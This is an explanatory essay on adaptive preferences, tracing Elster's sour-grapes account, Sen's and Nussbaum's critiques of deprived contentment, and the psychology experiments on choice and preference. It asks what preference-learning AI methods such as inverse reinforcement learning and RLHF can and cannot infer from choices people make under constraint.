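# Adaptive preferences and what AI should infer from them

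## Wants, constraints and how machines learn from choices

An adaptive preference is a preference that formed or changed because of the options open to the person who holds it. The philosopher Jon Elster introduced the term. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* recounts that his model was Aesop's fox, who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Philosophers and economists have long argued about what we can learn from such preferences about what is good for a person. The question also arises for AI, because many AI systems learn what people want from what they choose, and people choose under constraints. "Preference" here means a person's ranking of one option above another, whether shown in choice, words or feeling. Calling a preference adaptive does not imply that it is bad.

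### A worker who never applies for promotion

Take a worker who is good at her job and never applies for promotion. A well-known example is Donna Strickland, who was still an associate professor at the University of Waterloo when she shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Physics. Many observers connected her rank with the obstacles that women face in universities. Strickland told a different story in Times Higher Education's *More than a woman* (2018): "I just never applied." People had pointed out the promotion to her every time it came up, and she couldn't see what she would get for all the work. (Her university did promote her after the prize, according to CAUT's *Interview Donna Strickland*.)

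We have no particular reason to doubt her explanation. But an observer who had only a record of her not applying could not have inferred it, because the same record fits a worker who badly wants the promotion but is afraid of her boss, one who assumes the firm would turn her down, and one who used to want the job but no longer does.

Haegele (2022), in *Talent Hoarding in Organizations*, studied more than 30,000 white-collar and management employees of a large manufacturer in Germany. Managers there lose out when a good worker leaves the team, and three-quarters of them reported taking steps to keep people. Of the employees who answered a survey, 41% said they were afraid to apply for internal jobs in case their manager found out. When a manager was about to move to another team, and so no longer had a reason to hold anyone back, applications rose by 78%. The workers who applied only because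 the manager was leaving had a 49.1% chance of getting a new position, compared with an average of 27.6%.

A want that appears in the short period before a manager leaves was probably there all along. It is a blocked preference, one that a person still has but cannot act on, so her choices do not show it. The firm's rules did let anyone apply, but managers had attached a penalty to doing so. Some of the rise in applications may also have come from changed beliefs, because managers who hoard staff also lower those workers' public ratings and keep them out of visible training, which could make a worker think less of her chances.

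Beliefs can stop an application without any threat. Coffman, Collis and Kulkarni (2021), in *When to Apply?*, write the decision as an inequality. A person who is neutral about risk applies if and only if

P·A₁ + (1 − P)·A₀ − c ≥ A

Here P is the chance she thinks she has of getting the job, A₁ is what getting it is worth to her, A₀ is what she has left if she applies and fails, c is the cost of applying, and A is the value of not applying at all. P depends on how able she thinks she is and how high she thinks the bar is. In experiments with students, online workers and candidates on an employment website, women rated their own ability lower than men did in fields that people associate with men. They also placed the bar higher than men did, for all applicants. When the researchers spelled out what the better job required, the gap between qualified men and women narrowed. The published version,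 *Whether to Apply*, reports that clearer requirements led more of the qualified women to apply, with mixed effects on men. A few lines about qualifications are unlikely to have given anyone a new ambition, so they probably worked by changing P.

(Coffman and colleagues open their working paper with Strickland's "I never applied". It's an odd choice, since by her own account the trouble lay in A₁ and c, and she never mentioned her chances.)

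The remaining possibility is that the constraint changes the want. The best evidence comes from American lawyers. *Gender Promotion Gaps* (Azmat, Cuñat and Henry, 2023) uses a survey that followed people who joined the bar in 2000. Six or seven years after the bar exam, 60% of the men in private law firms and 32% of the women rated their aspiration to become a partner at eight or more, the paper's threshold for high aspirations. A quarter of the women had experienced harassment or demeaning comments early on, compared with about 5% of the men, and people with such experiences had lower aspirations. The survey also asked about expectations, so the authors could check whether people who reported low aspirations simply meant that they didn't expect to become partners. Aspirations and expectations were correlated, but aspirations accounted for about one and a half times as much of the promotion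 gap as expectations did.

That looks like an adaptive preference, but the evidence has gaps. The early survey asked whether these lawyers wanted to be powerful in the profession or to leave it, not whether they wanted to become partners. Men and women answered alike, so the fall in aspiration is inferred from answers to two different questions. Some women may also have deliberately lowered their aspirations because of the conflict between partnership and children, a possibility the authors raise. The working paper describes discrimination as affecting aspirations, while *Gender promotion gaps and career aspirations* (Azmat, Cuñat and Henry, 2025) describes the two only as "linked".

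An example with invented numbers shows why the record of applications is not enough to tell these workers apart. In this example, the present job has a value of zero and a rejected applicant goes back to it, so A and A₀ are both zero.

| Worker | Value of the promotion (A₁) | Chance she thinks she has (P) | Cost of applying (c) | Net gain from applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under no constraint | 30 | 0.5 | 6 | +9 |
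| Expects her manager to retaliate | 30 | 0.5 | 18 | −3 |
| Expects a rejection | 30 | 0.1 | 6 | −3 |
| Has come to care less | 6 | 0.5 | 6 | −3 |

Each constraint changes one entry, and all three bring the worker to −3. The researchers could tell the cases apart only because they had evidence besides the choice: a manager's departure that lowered c, a clearer job advert that raised P, or a direct question about ambition. A low A₁ is adaptive only if a constraint lowered it, and the last row doesn't show whether one did. Strickland may never have cared about the title.

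### Revealed preference and its assumptions

Economists can infer how a person ranks her options directly from her choices. A revealed preference is one that an observer attributes to a person based on what she chose. In the simplest version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* entry sets out, X is at least as good as Y for a person if she chose X from some set that also contained Y. For a shopper, the economist uses her purchases and the prices to work out her budget and which other baskets she could have afforded. He then ranks the basket she bought at least as high as all of those.

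Judging welfare by people's choices is attractive partly for practical reasons, since prices and purchases are often the only data on large populations. The method also began as an attempt to do economics without talking about mental states. It has moral appeal too, because it judges what is good for people by their own decisions, not by an economist's opinion of how they should live. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* defends choice on these grounds against self-reported well-being as the foundation for judging welfare, and keeps survey answers as a way to estimate what people would choose if properly informed.

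AI researchers adopted the approach because it is very hard to write down everything a machine should take into account. They try to learn it from people instead. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) traces this practice to rational choice theory and finds it in robotics, language models and recommender systems.

The method needs a known choice set, meaning the options that the person could in fact have chosen and knew about. An observer who read the German manufacturer's rulebook would have put "apply, with no consequences" on the menu, and 41% of the staff who answered the survey would have told him that it wasn't there. Ignorance does similar damage. Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, imagines a student who takes Spanish and would have taken Sanskrit if she had ever heard of it. Her choice of Spanish tells us nothing about how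 she ranks the two. (Mistakes about the menu can mislead a machine in more ways than these.)

It also needs a stable ranking. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* points out that neoclassical economists ordinarily assume people's preferences are stable and do not depend on context. One formal version of this assumption is the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference: someone who picks X when Y is available must not pick Y over X from another menu that has both. Sensible people break this rule. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a dinner guest called Erna politely leaves the last apple in the bowl, but would have taken it if there had been an orange as well. Changes over time cause a different problem. If a lawyer longed for partnership in her second year and no longer cares about it in her seventh, an observer who combines her choices from both years will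 infer a ranking that she never held in either.

Using revealed preferences to make people better off requires assuming that people are better off when they get what they prefer. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, deny that welfare is the satisfaction of preferences, because people often want things for the sake of others, and false beliefs can lead them to prefer what is worse for them. A preference ranking also orders a person's options without showing whether any of them is good for her. Baber describes a woman who stays in an abusive marriage because she believes, with good reason, that the alternative is homelessness. She does prefer staying to sleeping rough, but an observer could not tell from that preference alone that she is still badly off.

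### From behaviour to a reward function

Preference learning is any method an AI uses to estimate what people want, based on their choices, comparisons, ratings or behaviour. The estimate is usually a reward function, which gives each outcome a numerical score that the AI then tries to maximise.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and the machine searches for behaviour that earns a high score. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine infers the reward function from a person's behaviour, assuming that she is roughly maximising some reward over time. It calculates how probable the observed behaviour would be under each candidate reward function and keeps the candidates that explain it best. It can then act on them to help her.

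"Roughly" needs a definition, since people slip up. The standard one is Boltzmann-rational choice, which borrows its formula from statistical mechanics:

P(a) = exp(βr(a)) / Σ exp(βr(b))

P(a) is the probability that the person chooses option a, and is unrelated to the P in the job inequality. r(a) is the reward of a, meaning how good it is by her own standards, and exp is the exponential function. The sum in the denominator runs over every option b on the menu, including a, so the probabilities add up to one. β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows towards infinity, the probability that she takes the best option approaches one. Where outcomes are uncertain, r(a) is the expected value of choosing a.

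Suppose a learner with β set to 1 watches the workers in the table. For each of the three constrained workers, not applying beats applying by 3, so the formula gives a 95% chance that she doesn't apply. The learner considers only two hypotheses, that not applying is better by 3 or that applying is better by 3, and starts out thinking them equally likely. After one decision not to apply, the first is about 20 times as likely as the second. After three, the odds are about 8,000 to 1. The formula assumes that mistakes are random and average out with more data, but a frightening manager pushes every decision the same way, so more data only makes the learner more confident.

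The learner's conclusion is fine as a prediction of what these women will do next time, but it would be wrong to read it as "she would rather not be promoted". All three would take the promotion if someone handed it to them, including the woman who has come to care less about it, for whom it is still worth 6. To infer this, the learner would have to model each woman's beliefs and the downsides she faces separately from her wants, and it can't get these from her choice alone.

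Some of the ambiguity is mathematical. Adding the same amount to every reward leaves every probability unchanged, so the formula can recover how a person ranks her options but can't show whether all of them are bad. Doubling β and halving the rewards also changes nothing. Flipping the signs of both β and the rewards gives identical predictions too, so someone pursuing her goals is indistinguishable from someone who has the opposite goals and systematically acts against them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss this last problem and conclude that a learner needs realistic assumptions about how people think, as well as evidence of their behaviour.

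Researchers have applied the same idea to many kinds of behavior. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that a learner can treat a demonstration, a comparison, a push that moves a robot's arm away, or even switching the robot off as a choice that carries information about the reward. What the learner infers from each choice depends on what else it assumes the person could have done.

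### How people's judgements train language models

For language models, the usual evidence is a comparison in which the model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. Engineers use many of these picks to train a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. With two options, the Boltzmann formula depends only on the difference between their scores. If answer A scores 1 point above answer B and β is 1, a person should pick A about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the network so that its scores make people's actual picks as probable as possible. The language model is then trained by reinforcement learning, and the reward model grades its answers in place of a person. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Some developers collect ratings instead of comparisons and train the reward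 model to predict them. Others use direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

It is less clear what the picks mean than how engineers use them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that a "preference" in this formal sense might be a disposition to choose something, a liking for it, or a considered judgement that it is better. A rater who clicks on the left-hand answer could be expressing any of these. She is also choosing between two texts that the model generated.

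By 2026, comparisons are one of several training signals. *RubricHub* (2026) describes how developers added verifiable rewards, which come from checks such as whether code passes its tests or a mathematical answer is correct, and then rubrics for tasks without such checks. A rubric is a list of explicit criteria. Typically, another language model judges an answer on each criterion and the training system combines the results into a single score (*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, 2026). Preferences and rubrics are now the two dominant kinds of feedback where answers can't be checked, according to *JudgmentBench* (2026). In Constitutional AI, people write a list of principles and a language model uses it to generate the preference data. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) surveys this and other ways of getting more out of limited human supervision.

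These additions make training depend less on raters' clicks. Whether a program passes its tests doesn't depend on what anyone has got used to. But people decide what goes into rubrics and principles, and some researchers derive rubrics from human comparisons. *RubricCraft* (2026) warns that once a rubric becomes a reward, its defects become the model's target. If the people who write the criteria or make the comparisons have learned to expect little, their low expectations can become part of that target too.

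### What a person wants, and how much it should count

Suppose a learner gets everything right about one of the lawyers. She knows her chances, nobody is standing in her way, and after some years of demeaning remarks she no longer much wants to be a partner. The learner has correctly inferred what she wants, and evidence could have shown that inference to be wrong.

How much weight the lawyer's want should have is a moral question, and watching her for another ten years would not settle it. An AI career assistant would face this question when deciding whether to mention the partnership track. One view is that the want is hers and should count in full, and that discounting it is paternalism, which means overriding or steering someone's choice for her own good. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Serene Khader urges us to treat oppressed people as agents who choose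 reasonably among limited options. Others would give more weight to what the lawyer would prefer after calm reflection with full information, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there seems to be no easy way to find this out.

Terlazzo (2018) argues in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* that the same adaptive preference can be bad for its holder from the standpoint of one time in her life and unobjectionable from the standpoint of another. At 25, the lawyer might have been appalled by the indifference she is at peace with at 45.

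Whether the lawyer still wants the partnership is a separate question from how much weight her indifference deserves. Someone who thinks it deserves little weight may find it more comfortable to say that deep down she still wants the partnership, and perhaps she does. But that claim about her psychology needs the kind of evidence Haegele had when applications came in after the managers left.

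## The fox and the grapes: Elster's account of adaptive preference

In Aesop's fable, a hungry fox jumps for some grapes on a high vine, can't reach them, and walks away saying they are sour. In the French poet La Fontaine's seventeenth-century version, the fox calls the grapes too green and fit only for louts, and La Fontaine ends by asking whether that wasn't better than complaining.

Those lines open a chapter of Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983). Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, had made much the same argument in an essay a year earlier. He was criticizing utilitarianism, particularly the idea that a just society is one that satisfies people's wants as far as possible. By that standard, the fox loses nothing if someone keeps him from the grapes, since he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them because he was convinced he couldn't have them. Elster thought it hard to defend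 excluding the fox by appealing to a preference that the exclusion had produced.

### A change behind the fox's back

Elster's account starts from the frustration of wanting a great many things you can't have. He thought a psychological process could relieve this tension without the person choosing or noticing it. He modeled the process on the reduction of cognitive dissonance, from the psychologist Leon Festinger's theory that people feel discomfort when two of their thoughts clash and tend to adjust one of them. The fox wants the grapes but knows he can't get them. Since he can't bring them within reach, he stops wanting them.

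Plenty of other things can bring a person's wants into line with her options, and Elster went to some trouble to keep them apart. One is learning. He borrows a case from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a farm labourer earns less than he would in a factory but prefers to stay in the countryside. If he moves to the city and comes to like it, he may have learned what city life offers, or he may just have got used to it. Elster would look at what happens when he goes back. Someone who has learned something still knows it in the countryside and goes on preferring the city, while a merely adapted preference swings back to country life. The difference matters because a person who has tried both lives is a better judge of them than a person who knows only one. But if the labourer prefers whichever place he happens to be in, his preferences are no help in deciding where he should live. (Elster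 adds that the test isn't infallible, since an addiction can also outlast the conditions that produced it.)

The labourer could also have changed his wants on purpose. Elster calls this character planning, and his examples are the Stoics and Buddhists, who trained themselves not to want what they couldn't have. A character planner notices that she is frustrated, understands why, and acts on a second-order desire, meaning a desire about which desires to have. Elster thinks she remains free when she does this. He also thinks the unnoticed process tends to make people devalue what they can't have, and by more than they need to, whereas a planner often tries to find more to like in what she can get. In his example, a man in a less than perfect marriage can dwell on the faults of the women who turned him down, or he can cultivate the good points of the one who accepted him.

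People sometimes restrict their own options because of what they want, which Elster calls precommitment. A couple might marry, for example, so that neither can leave on a whim. The fox's case runs the other way, since he stops wanting the grapes because he can't reach them. Elster points out that the two can become hard to tell apart over the years, as the couple may stay in love partly because they made it harder to leave.

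Elster also distinguishes adaptation from manipulation. In his account, people adapt because they find frustration intolerable. Their contentment may benefit a ruler, but he thinks this benefit does not explain it, and he doubts that rulers can produce such contentment deliberately.

Finally, a person can change what he believes instead of what he wants. Elster imagines a man who doesn't get a promotion he coveted. If he tells himself that his superiors are afraid of his ability, he is thinking wishfully about the facts. If he decides that the top job isn't worth having, he has an adaptive preference. He might also rearrange his life to enjoy the free time that goes with the lesser job, which would be character planning.

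The fox is an awkward example of adaptive preference, because "too green" is a claim about the grapes. If he has talked himself into believing it, he has a mistaken belief about these grapes but may like ripe ones as much as ever. Elster noticed this about the French version of the fable but kept the name "sour grapes".

### Would the want come back?

Elster's test is to restore the old situation and see whether the old preference comes back. The labourer's return to the countryside is the simplest version. If the fox eats the grapes once the vine is lowered, his contempt for them depended on their being out of reach.

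However, Breakey suggests in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that people in Elster's examples don't really stop wanting the thing, but get into the habit of dwelling on its defects. When it becomes available, they drop the habit and admit that they wanted it all along. Their preference would then be blocked rather than changed. Seeing people choose something once it is available doesn't show whether they had stopped wanting it for a while or wanted it throughout. At the German manufacturer, applications jumped when managers were about to leave, but the jump alone fits either explanation. The better evidence for a blocked preference is that many of the staff surveyed said they had been afraid to apply.

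Elster also proposed, tentatively, a formal condition. Let S₁ and S₂ be two sets of available options. Write x P₁ y if a person strictly prefers x to y when S₁ is what she has, and x P₂ y if she does so when S₂ is what she has. Her preferences pass as autonomous only if there is no pair for which

x P₁ y and y P₂ x

Elster allows a person to stop caring about a difference that used to matter to her, or to start caring about a new one, but not to reverse a ranking. When the fox gives up on grapes, he shouldn't also go from liking raspberries more than strawberries to liking strawberries more. Elster's other example is a free man who would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard. Once inside, he would rather be a guard than anything else, even a free civilian. Had he merely become indifferent between freedom and imprisonment, while still ranking both above being a guard, Elster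 would have credited him with truly Stoic self-mastery.

As it stands, the condition is too broad. A labourer who discovers he was wrong about the city also reverses a strict preference, and Elster wants society to rely on that kind of informed preference. So we would still have to send the labourer back to the countryside to see whether the new ranking lasts.

Even if a person's situation never changes, we can tell that a lack of alternatives didn't shape her want if she knows she is free to act on it or not. Donna Strickland knew she was free to apply for promotion or not, so by this criterion her lack of interest was not adaptive, although Elster allows that other disreputable processes could lie behind a want that passes. Someone who openly wants many things she can't have also probably doesn't tend to limit her wants to what she can get.

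### Happier before the factories

Elster's main example against utilitarianism is the Industrial Revolution in Britain. He asks us to compare life before industry, early industrial life, and a possible society in which more people share the benefits. People want different things before and after the factories arrive, so each way of life gets two scores, one for each set of wants. The numbers here are invented to fit his assumptions.

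| Total satisfaction | Before industry | Early industrial life | Industry with wider benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged by pre-industrial wants | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Judged by industrial wants | 3 | 6 | 12 |

Before industry, people have the life they rank best of the three, and they score 10. Factories then raise their incomes but raise their wants by more. Their score falls to 6, and they long for the third life, which would give them 12. Going back would leave them at 3, at least until their wants shrank again.

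A utilitarian who uses only people's rankings cannot make a recommendation here, because pre-industrial people rank the old life first and industrial people rank it last. One who thinks satisfaction can be added up must prefer the old life, since 10 is more than 6. Elster finds this unacceptable. He thinks some gains in autonomy are worth a loss of satisfaction, including the gain when people realise what they might have. Nobody would want to solve social problems by handing out tranquillisers, and he sees adaptation as a way for people to tranquillise themselves.

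Elster admits a gap in the argument. Sociologists who studied American soldiers in the Second World War found more frustration about promotion in the services where the chances were good. The soldiers may have started to want more, but they may also have overestimated their chances. A utilitarian could dismiss disappointment that comes from unrealistic hopes and so avoid condemning the Industrial Revolution. In practice, hopes and wants influence each other, and Elster sees no simple way to separate the two kinds of frustration.

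Elster's conclusion about evidence doesn't depend on how that dispute is resolved. Satisfaction that comes from resignation can look exactly like satisfaction from getting what one freely wanted. To tell them apart, we need to know how the want arose, which a record of someone's current choices doesn't show. Elster therefore argues that ethics has to consider the history of people's wants. He gives reasons not to take an adapted want at face value, but no rule for how much less it should count.

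### What is wrong with a want you didn't notice acquiring?

Elster objects that adapted wants lack autonomy, so they aren't the person's own in the way a deliberately chosen aim is. He never managed to define autonomy, and settled for treating wants as autonomous if they remain after we remove those that arose in suspect ways. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, points out that this is circular, because we can't explain what is bad about adaptation by saying it undermines autonomy if all we know about autonomy is that adaptation undermines it.

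The fox is also hard to distinguish from a Stoic, since both come to want less because they can get less. Elster calls the fox's change causal, but deliberate planning has causes too. He stresses that the fox doesn't notice the change, but people don't usually notice themselves coming to want food or sleep either, and hunger doesn't threaten autonomy. Finally, he suggests that a drive shapes the fox's wants, while a planner's second-order desires shape hers. Colburn answers with a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman raised to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes, and wishes she didn't have such disobedient feelings. If she trains herself out of them, she is acting on a second-order desire, but that desire may itself be an adaptation to a society with little room for independent women.

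Colburn's own answer is that adaptation works by covert influence. An influence is covert if it could no longer explain a person's preference once she knew about it. Suppose a cinema flashes single-frame pictures of ice cream during a film and the audience comes out wanting some. Anyone who learns about the pictures must either find another reason for wanting ice cream or regard the want as an intrusion. Similarly, the fox can't go on believing that the grapes are sour once he realises that his only reason for thinking so is that he can't reach them. A Stoic, by contrast, can know why she gave up a want and be content with the reason.

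That distinction is clean, but it leaves out a lot of what people usually call adaptation. One of the American lawyers might say that she lost interest in partnership because of how the partners treated her. In that case, a constraint changed what she wanted, but not covertly.

Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, denies that a covert origin shows anything wrong with a preference. What caused a want doesn't settle whether there is good reason to keep it, and ice cream may be worth having however the cinema made you want it. Bruckner's own test is whether the person would endorse her preference on reflection. He later added that she should consider how she came by it as well as what it is for. Breakey's example of Amy shows the appeal of judging wants this way. Amy's parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to get rich from her talent. She is now free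 of them and loves the game, and it would harm her to stop her playing, whatever we think of her parents.

Friedman's housewife is a harder case for Bruckner. She might reflect carefully and still approve of her obedience, because she would judge it by values that came from the same upbringing. Requiring full information as well would not help an observer much, because the observer can't easily find out what she would think if she had it.

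Luc Bovens looks for the difference in the preferences themselves, arguing in *Sour grapes and character planning* (1992) that character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences, whereas sour grapes does not. The fox changes his mind about these particular grapes without rethinking what makes grapes good. Someone who fails to get a job may likewise decide that it wasn't worth having, then apply for an identical one across the street. A planner would have changed her reasons too, perhaps by coming to care more about her evenings than her salary, and she would judge both jobs accordingly. This account is attractive for an observer because a person's behaviour can show that they treat similar options differently.

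David Zimmerman replies that the fox could persuade himself that all grapes of that colour are sour. The fox's preferences would then be consistent, but his reasoning would be no better. In *Sour Grapes, Self-Abnegation and Character Building*, Zimmerman also doubts that deliberately changing one's preferences is always harmless. A person may consciously give up her desires out of resignation to oppression, and her autonomy can still suffer.

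### The Stoic defence

The Stoics would have had some sympathy with La Fontaine's question. Epictetus taught that anyone who desires things outside his control will be disappointed. Breakey defends a version of this under the name "Hellenistic adaptation", in which a person drops a desire because, in her situation, it doesn't contribute to her happiness. An unattainable desire disappoints us when we fail, makes us anxious while we try, and takes effort away from our other desires, and sometimes the wanting itself hurts. Getting over a former lover is a common example of dropping such a desire. Even the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, a critic of adaptive preferences, accepts that we are better off for having stopped wishing we could fly.

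Breakey agrees that the fox is irrational, but only because it believes without evidence that nobody would want the grapes. If the fox had instead concluded that it would be happier not wanting them, Breakey thinks it would have done nothing wrong. He thinks this holds even when the change is largely unconscious, and here he disagrees with Elster. Tore Sandven, in *Autonomy, Adaptation, and Rationality* (1999), also rejects Elster's view that adapting one's desires to what is possible is incompatible with autonomy.

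The defence is most convincing when nothing can be done about the constraint, as with gravity. A manager who hoards staff can be challenged, but workers who have stopped wanting to move are unlikely to complain about him, so the adaptation that spares them frustration also helps to keep him in place. The worry is greater when people have adapted to going without food or schooling. Breakey himself would treat adapted preferences as genuine guides for the person who holds them but would be cautious about their role in political decisions.

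### Experiments on choosing and wanting

Psychologists can test whether wants shift as Elster describes. Sharot (2010) credits Jack Brehm with the first experimental demonstration, in 1956, that choosing alters preferences. In Brehm's free-choice design, people rate some items, choose between two they like about equally, and then rate the items again. Typically the chosen item's rating rises and the rejected one's falls, a pattern known as spreading. For half a century most psychologists explained it by dissonance, arguing that people who have given something up feel better if they can think less of it.

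Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, argued in 2010 that spreading can appear when nobody's preferences have changed. A made-up example shows how. Suppose a woman likes one poster at 6 out of 10 and another at 4, and her tastes never change. Ratings are a bit random, and the first time she happens to give both posters a 5. Asked to choose, she has an 80% chance of taking the one that she really likes better. When she rates them again she gets it right, with a 6 and a 4. If she took the better poster, the chosen one has risen by 1 and the rejected one has fallen by 1, which makes a spread of 2. If she took the other poster, the spread is −2. On average it is

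0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−2) = 1.2

Her choice reflected something about her tastes that her first ratings had missed and her later ratings included. An experimenter could easily mistake the difference between the ratings for a change in her tastes.

Researchers can check for this problem with a comparison group that gives both sets of ratings before choosing. The choice can't have affected those ratings, but in the example they would still show an average spread of 1.2. Only a larger spread among people who make their choice after the first set of ratings and before the second is evidence that choosing changed anything.

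Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, show that the mathematical proof behind the critique is incorrect, though they can rescue a version of the result. They also note that spreading occurs in blind choice, where people choose without seeing the options and so can't reveal a taste for one over the other. Johansson (2013) found that choices can affect later preferences, using choice blindness, a technique in which the experimenter secretly swaps the options after the choice so that people think they chose what they had in fact rejected. Chen and Risen's explanation would fit poorly with any shift towards the option people had rejected, because their original choice favoured the other one.

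*Choice both affects and reflects preferences* (2014) takes the compromise position stated in its title. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, pooled experiments whose designs avoid the flaw and concluded that choice does change preferences. So the effect probably exists, but the older experiments are a poor guide to its size, since some of the spreading they measured may have been an artefact.

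None of these people was quite in the fox's position, however, because they could have had the item they turned down, while he never had the option of eating the grapes. The experiments support the mechanism Elster took from Festinger, but extending it from things people reject to things they can't have requires a further inference.

*Does choice change preferences* points out a difficulty for anyone who infers wants from behaviour by assuming that preferences are stable. If people come to like what they have chosen, choosing may have created some of the preference that an observer finds in a long run of their choices.

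### When the fox walks away

Someone who saw the fox jump for the grapes would know that he wanted them, but someone who only saw him leave would know much less. The grapes were not in his choice set, so leaving without them doesn't show that he preferred anything else to them. At most, it shows that he preferred leaving to jumping again, as any fox would once he thought another jump would almost certainly fail, however much he wanted the grapes.

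The fox's remark that the grapes are sour doesn't show whether he still wants them. He might believe it, or he might still be hungry and not want to look foolish. He might even have what psychologists call learned helplessness, which Breakey describes as still having desires but no longer treating them as reasons to act.

Watching the fox near a low vine would be more informative than watching him pass the same high vine every day, which would help no more than watching the workers continue not to apply. If he eats from the low vine, he likes grapes, and the height of the first vine is enough to explain why he left it alone. If he ignores the low vine too, he may have lost his taste for grapes or given up trying, or he may believe, like Zimmerman's thorough fox, that all grapes are sour. If he believes that, he would need to taste one to test the belief.

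## Widows in Bengal and Jayamma in Kerala: Sen and Nussbaum on deprived contentment

In 1944, just after a terrible famine in Bengal, researchers from the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health surveyed the health of people around Singur, near Calcutta. Lal and Seal (1949) published the results in *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*. Amartya Sen later picked out one comparison from the survey, which Nussbaum recounts in *Women and Human Development*. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", but only 2.5% of the widows did, and none of them chose "indifferent".

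If the answers were accurate, the widows would be much the healthier group. Sen thought this very unlikely, because widows in India tend to have worse access to food and medical care. He concluded that people who quietly accept a bad fate feel less dissatisfied with it, so measuring welfare by satisfaction underrates their deprivation. We can call it deprived contentment when people are satisfied with a life that lacks basic goods because they have gotten used to the lack.

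### What the widows' answers could mean

The surveyors asked about health and not about what anyone wanted, so the answers can't directly show an adaptive preference. A widow may have wanted to be healthy as much as any widower did, but had a low standard for what healthy meant. If she and the other widows she knew had been tired and underfed for years, she might have called that normal. In that case her perception of herself had adapted, rather than her preference. She may also have known she was unwell but thought it wasn't her place to complain. Or the question may have made little sense to her. *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (Sen 1987) mentions a common observation that a rural Indian woman asked about her personal welfare may answer by describing her family's.

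None of the widows called their health "indifferent", a vaguer category than illness and, in Sen's view, a more subjective one. It would be very odd for a few women in a deprived group to be ill and all the others to be well, with nobody in between. The widows seem more likely to have reported definite illnesses and left out anything milder, which fits a low standard for good health as well as it fits a reluctance to complain. A doctor could have found out whether the women were unwell, and someone they trusted could have asked them in private whether they knew it.

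The widowers' circumstances could also account for some of the gap. Nussbaum remarks that privileged people get used to being looked after and may feel unusually discontented when the person who looked after them is gone. Widowers could remarry much more easily than widows could, so the men who were still widowers in 1944 may have been older or sicker than most. Neither point explains why no widow chose "indifferent".

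Survey results also depend on who answers. Sen discusses another survey from the famine, in which a researcher asked people receiving cooked food which of their relatives had died. The answers suggested that the famine had killed more men than women. But he seems to have asked more women than men, and a woman usually has more male than female relatives in her immediate family, counting her husband. Fuller data showed about the same balance of male and female deaths as in ordinary years. If the head of the household answered for everyone at Singur, some of the reports that widows were in good health may have come from their brothers-in-law.

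If something did keep the widows from reporting illness, it doesn't seem to have been permanent. In a national survey sixty years later, older Indian widows reported more illness than widowers did.

The Singur survey is therefore weak evidence that deprivation changes what people want. It is somewhat better evidence that people's accounts of their lives can differ from how they actually live. Sen's argument depends only on this second claim.

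### From satisfaction to capabilities

In *The Standard of Living*, Sen (1985) argues that happiness is one of the things that make a life go well, but not the only one. He asks us to consider someone who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, and whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made content with his lot. If how well his life is going depended only on how satisfied he is with it, he would be doing as well as any healthy and prosperous person who feels equally content, which Sen finds impossible to believe.

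Someone might retreat to the claim that satisfaction is at least a good gauge of whether people have what they value. Sen answers that a person can still value something she lacks and have learnt to be happy without it. She could say so without contradicting herself. Desire isn't a reliable gauge either, in his view, because people can spare themselves a lot of disappointment by wanting only what seems feasible. (Elster's objection to this kind of trimming was that it undermines autonomy. Sen objects that it makes deprived people look better off than they are.)

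In an example from Sen, a person ranks all her options the same way in two periods but gets less satisfaction from each in the second. Reversing the example gives a simple model of resignation, here with made-up numbers.

| Satisfaction from | A good diet | A poor diet |
|---|---|---|
| While her husband was alive | 6 | 2 |
| After years of resignation | 8 | 7 |

This woman always ranks a good diet above a poor one. Suppose she had the good diet while her husband was alive and has the poor one now. Her satisfaction has risen from 6 to 7, although by her own ranking she is worse off. A planner who had one good diet to give and wanted to maximize total satisfaction would also pass her over, because giving it to her adds only 1 to the total, while giving it to a woman who hasn't resigned herself adds 4.

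An AI that maximised satisfaction scores would make the same mistake, and at Singur it would have sent the doctor to the widowers. An AI that had correctly learned the woman's ranking would rank the good diet higher. So Sen's argument seriously weakens the case for satisfaction as a measure of welfare, but it does much less to weaken the view that people are better off when they get the option they prefer.

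Sen's alternative is to look at what a person can do and be. He calls what she actually does or is, such as being well nourished or taking part in village life, her functionings. A capability is a real opportunity for a functioning, whether or not she uses it. His examples include being able to avoid preventable illness and early death, to read and write, and to appear in public without shame. Sen admits that someone still has to judge how much each of these matters, but an underfed widow is deprived regardless of how she says she feels.

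Some of Sen's evidence doesn't depend on asking people how they feel. When he was writing, in the 1980s, there were about 106 women for every 100 men in Europe and North America, and 97 in less developed countries overall. If India had had Africa's ratio of women to men, it would have had about 30 million more women. Within India, the number of women per 100 men ranged from 87 or 88 in Haryana and Punjab to 103 in Kerala. Sen treats these figures as the visible part of inequalities that are mostly much harder to observe.

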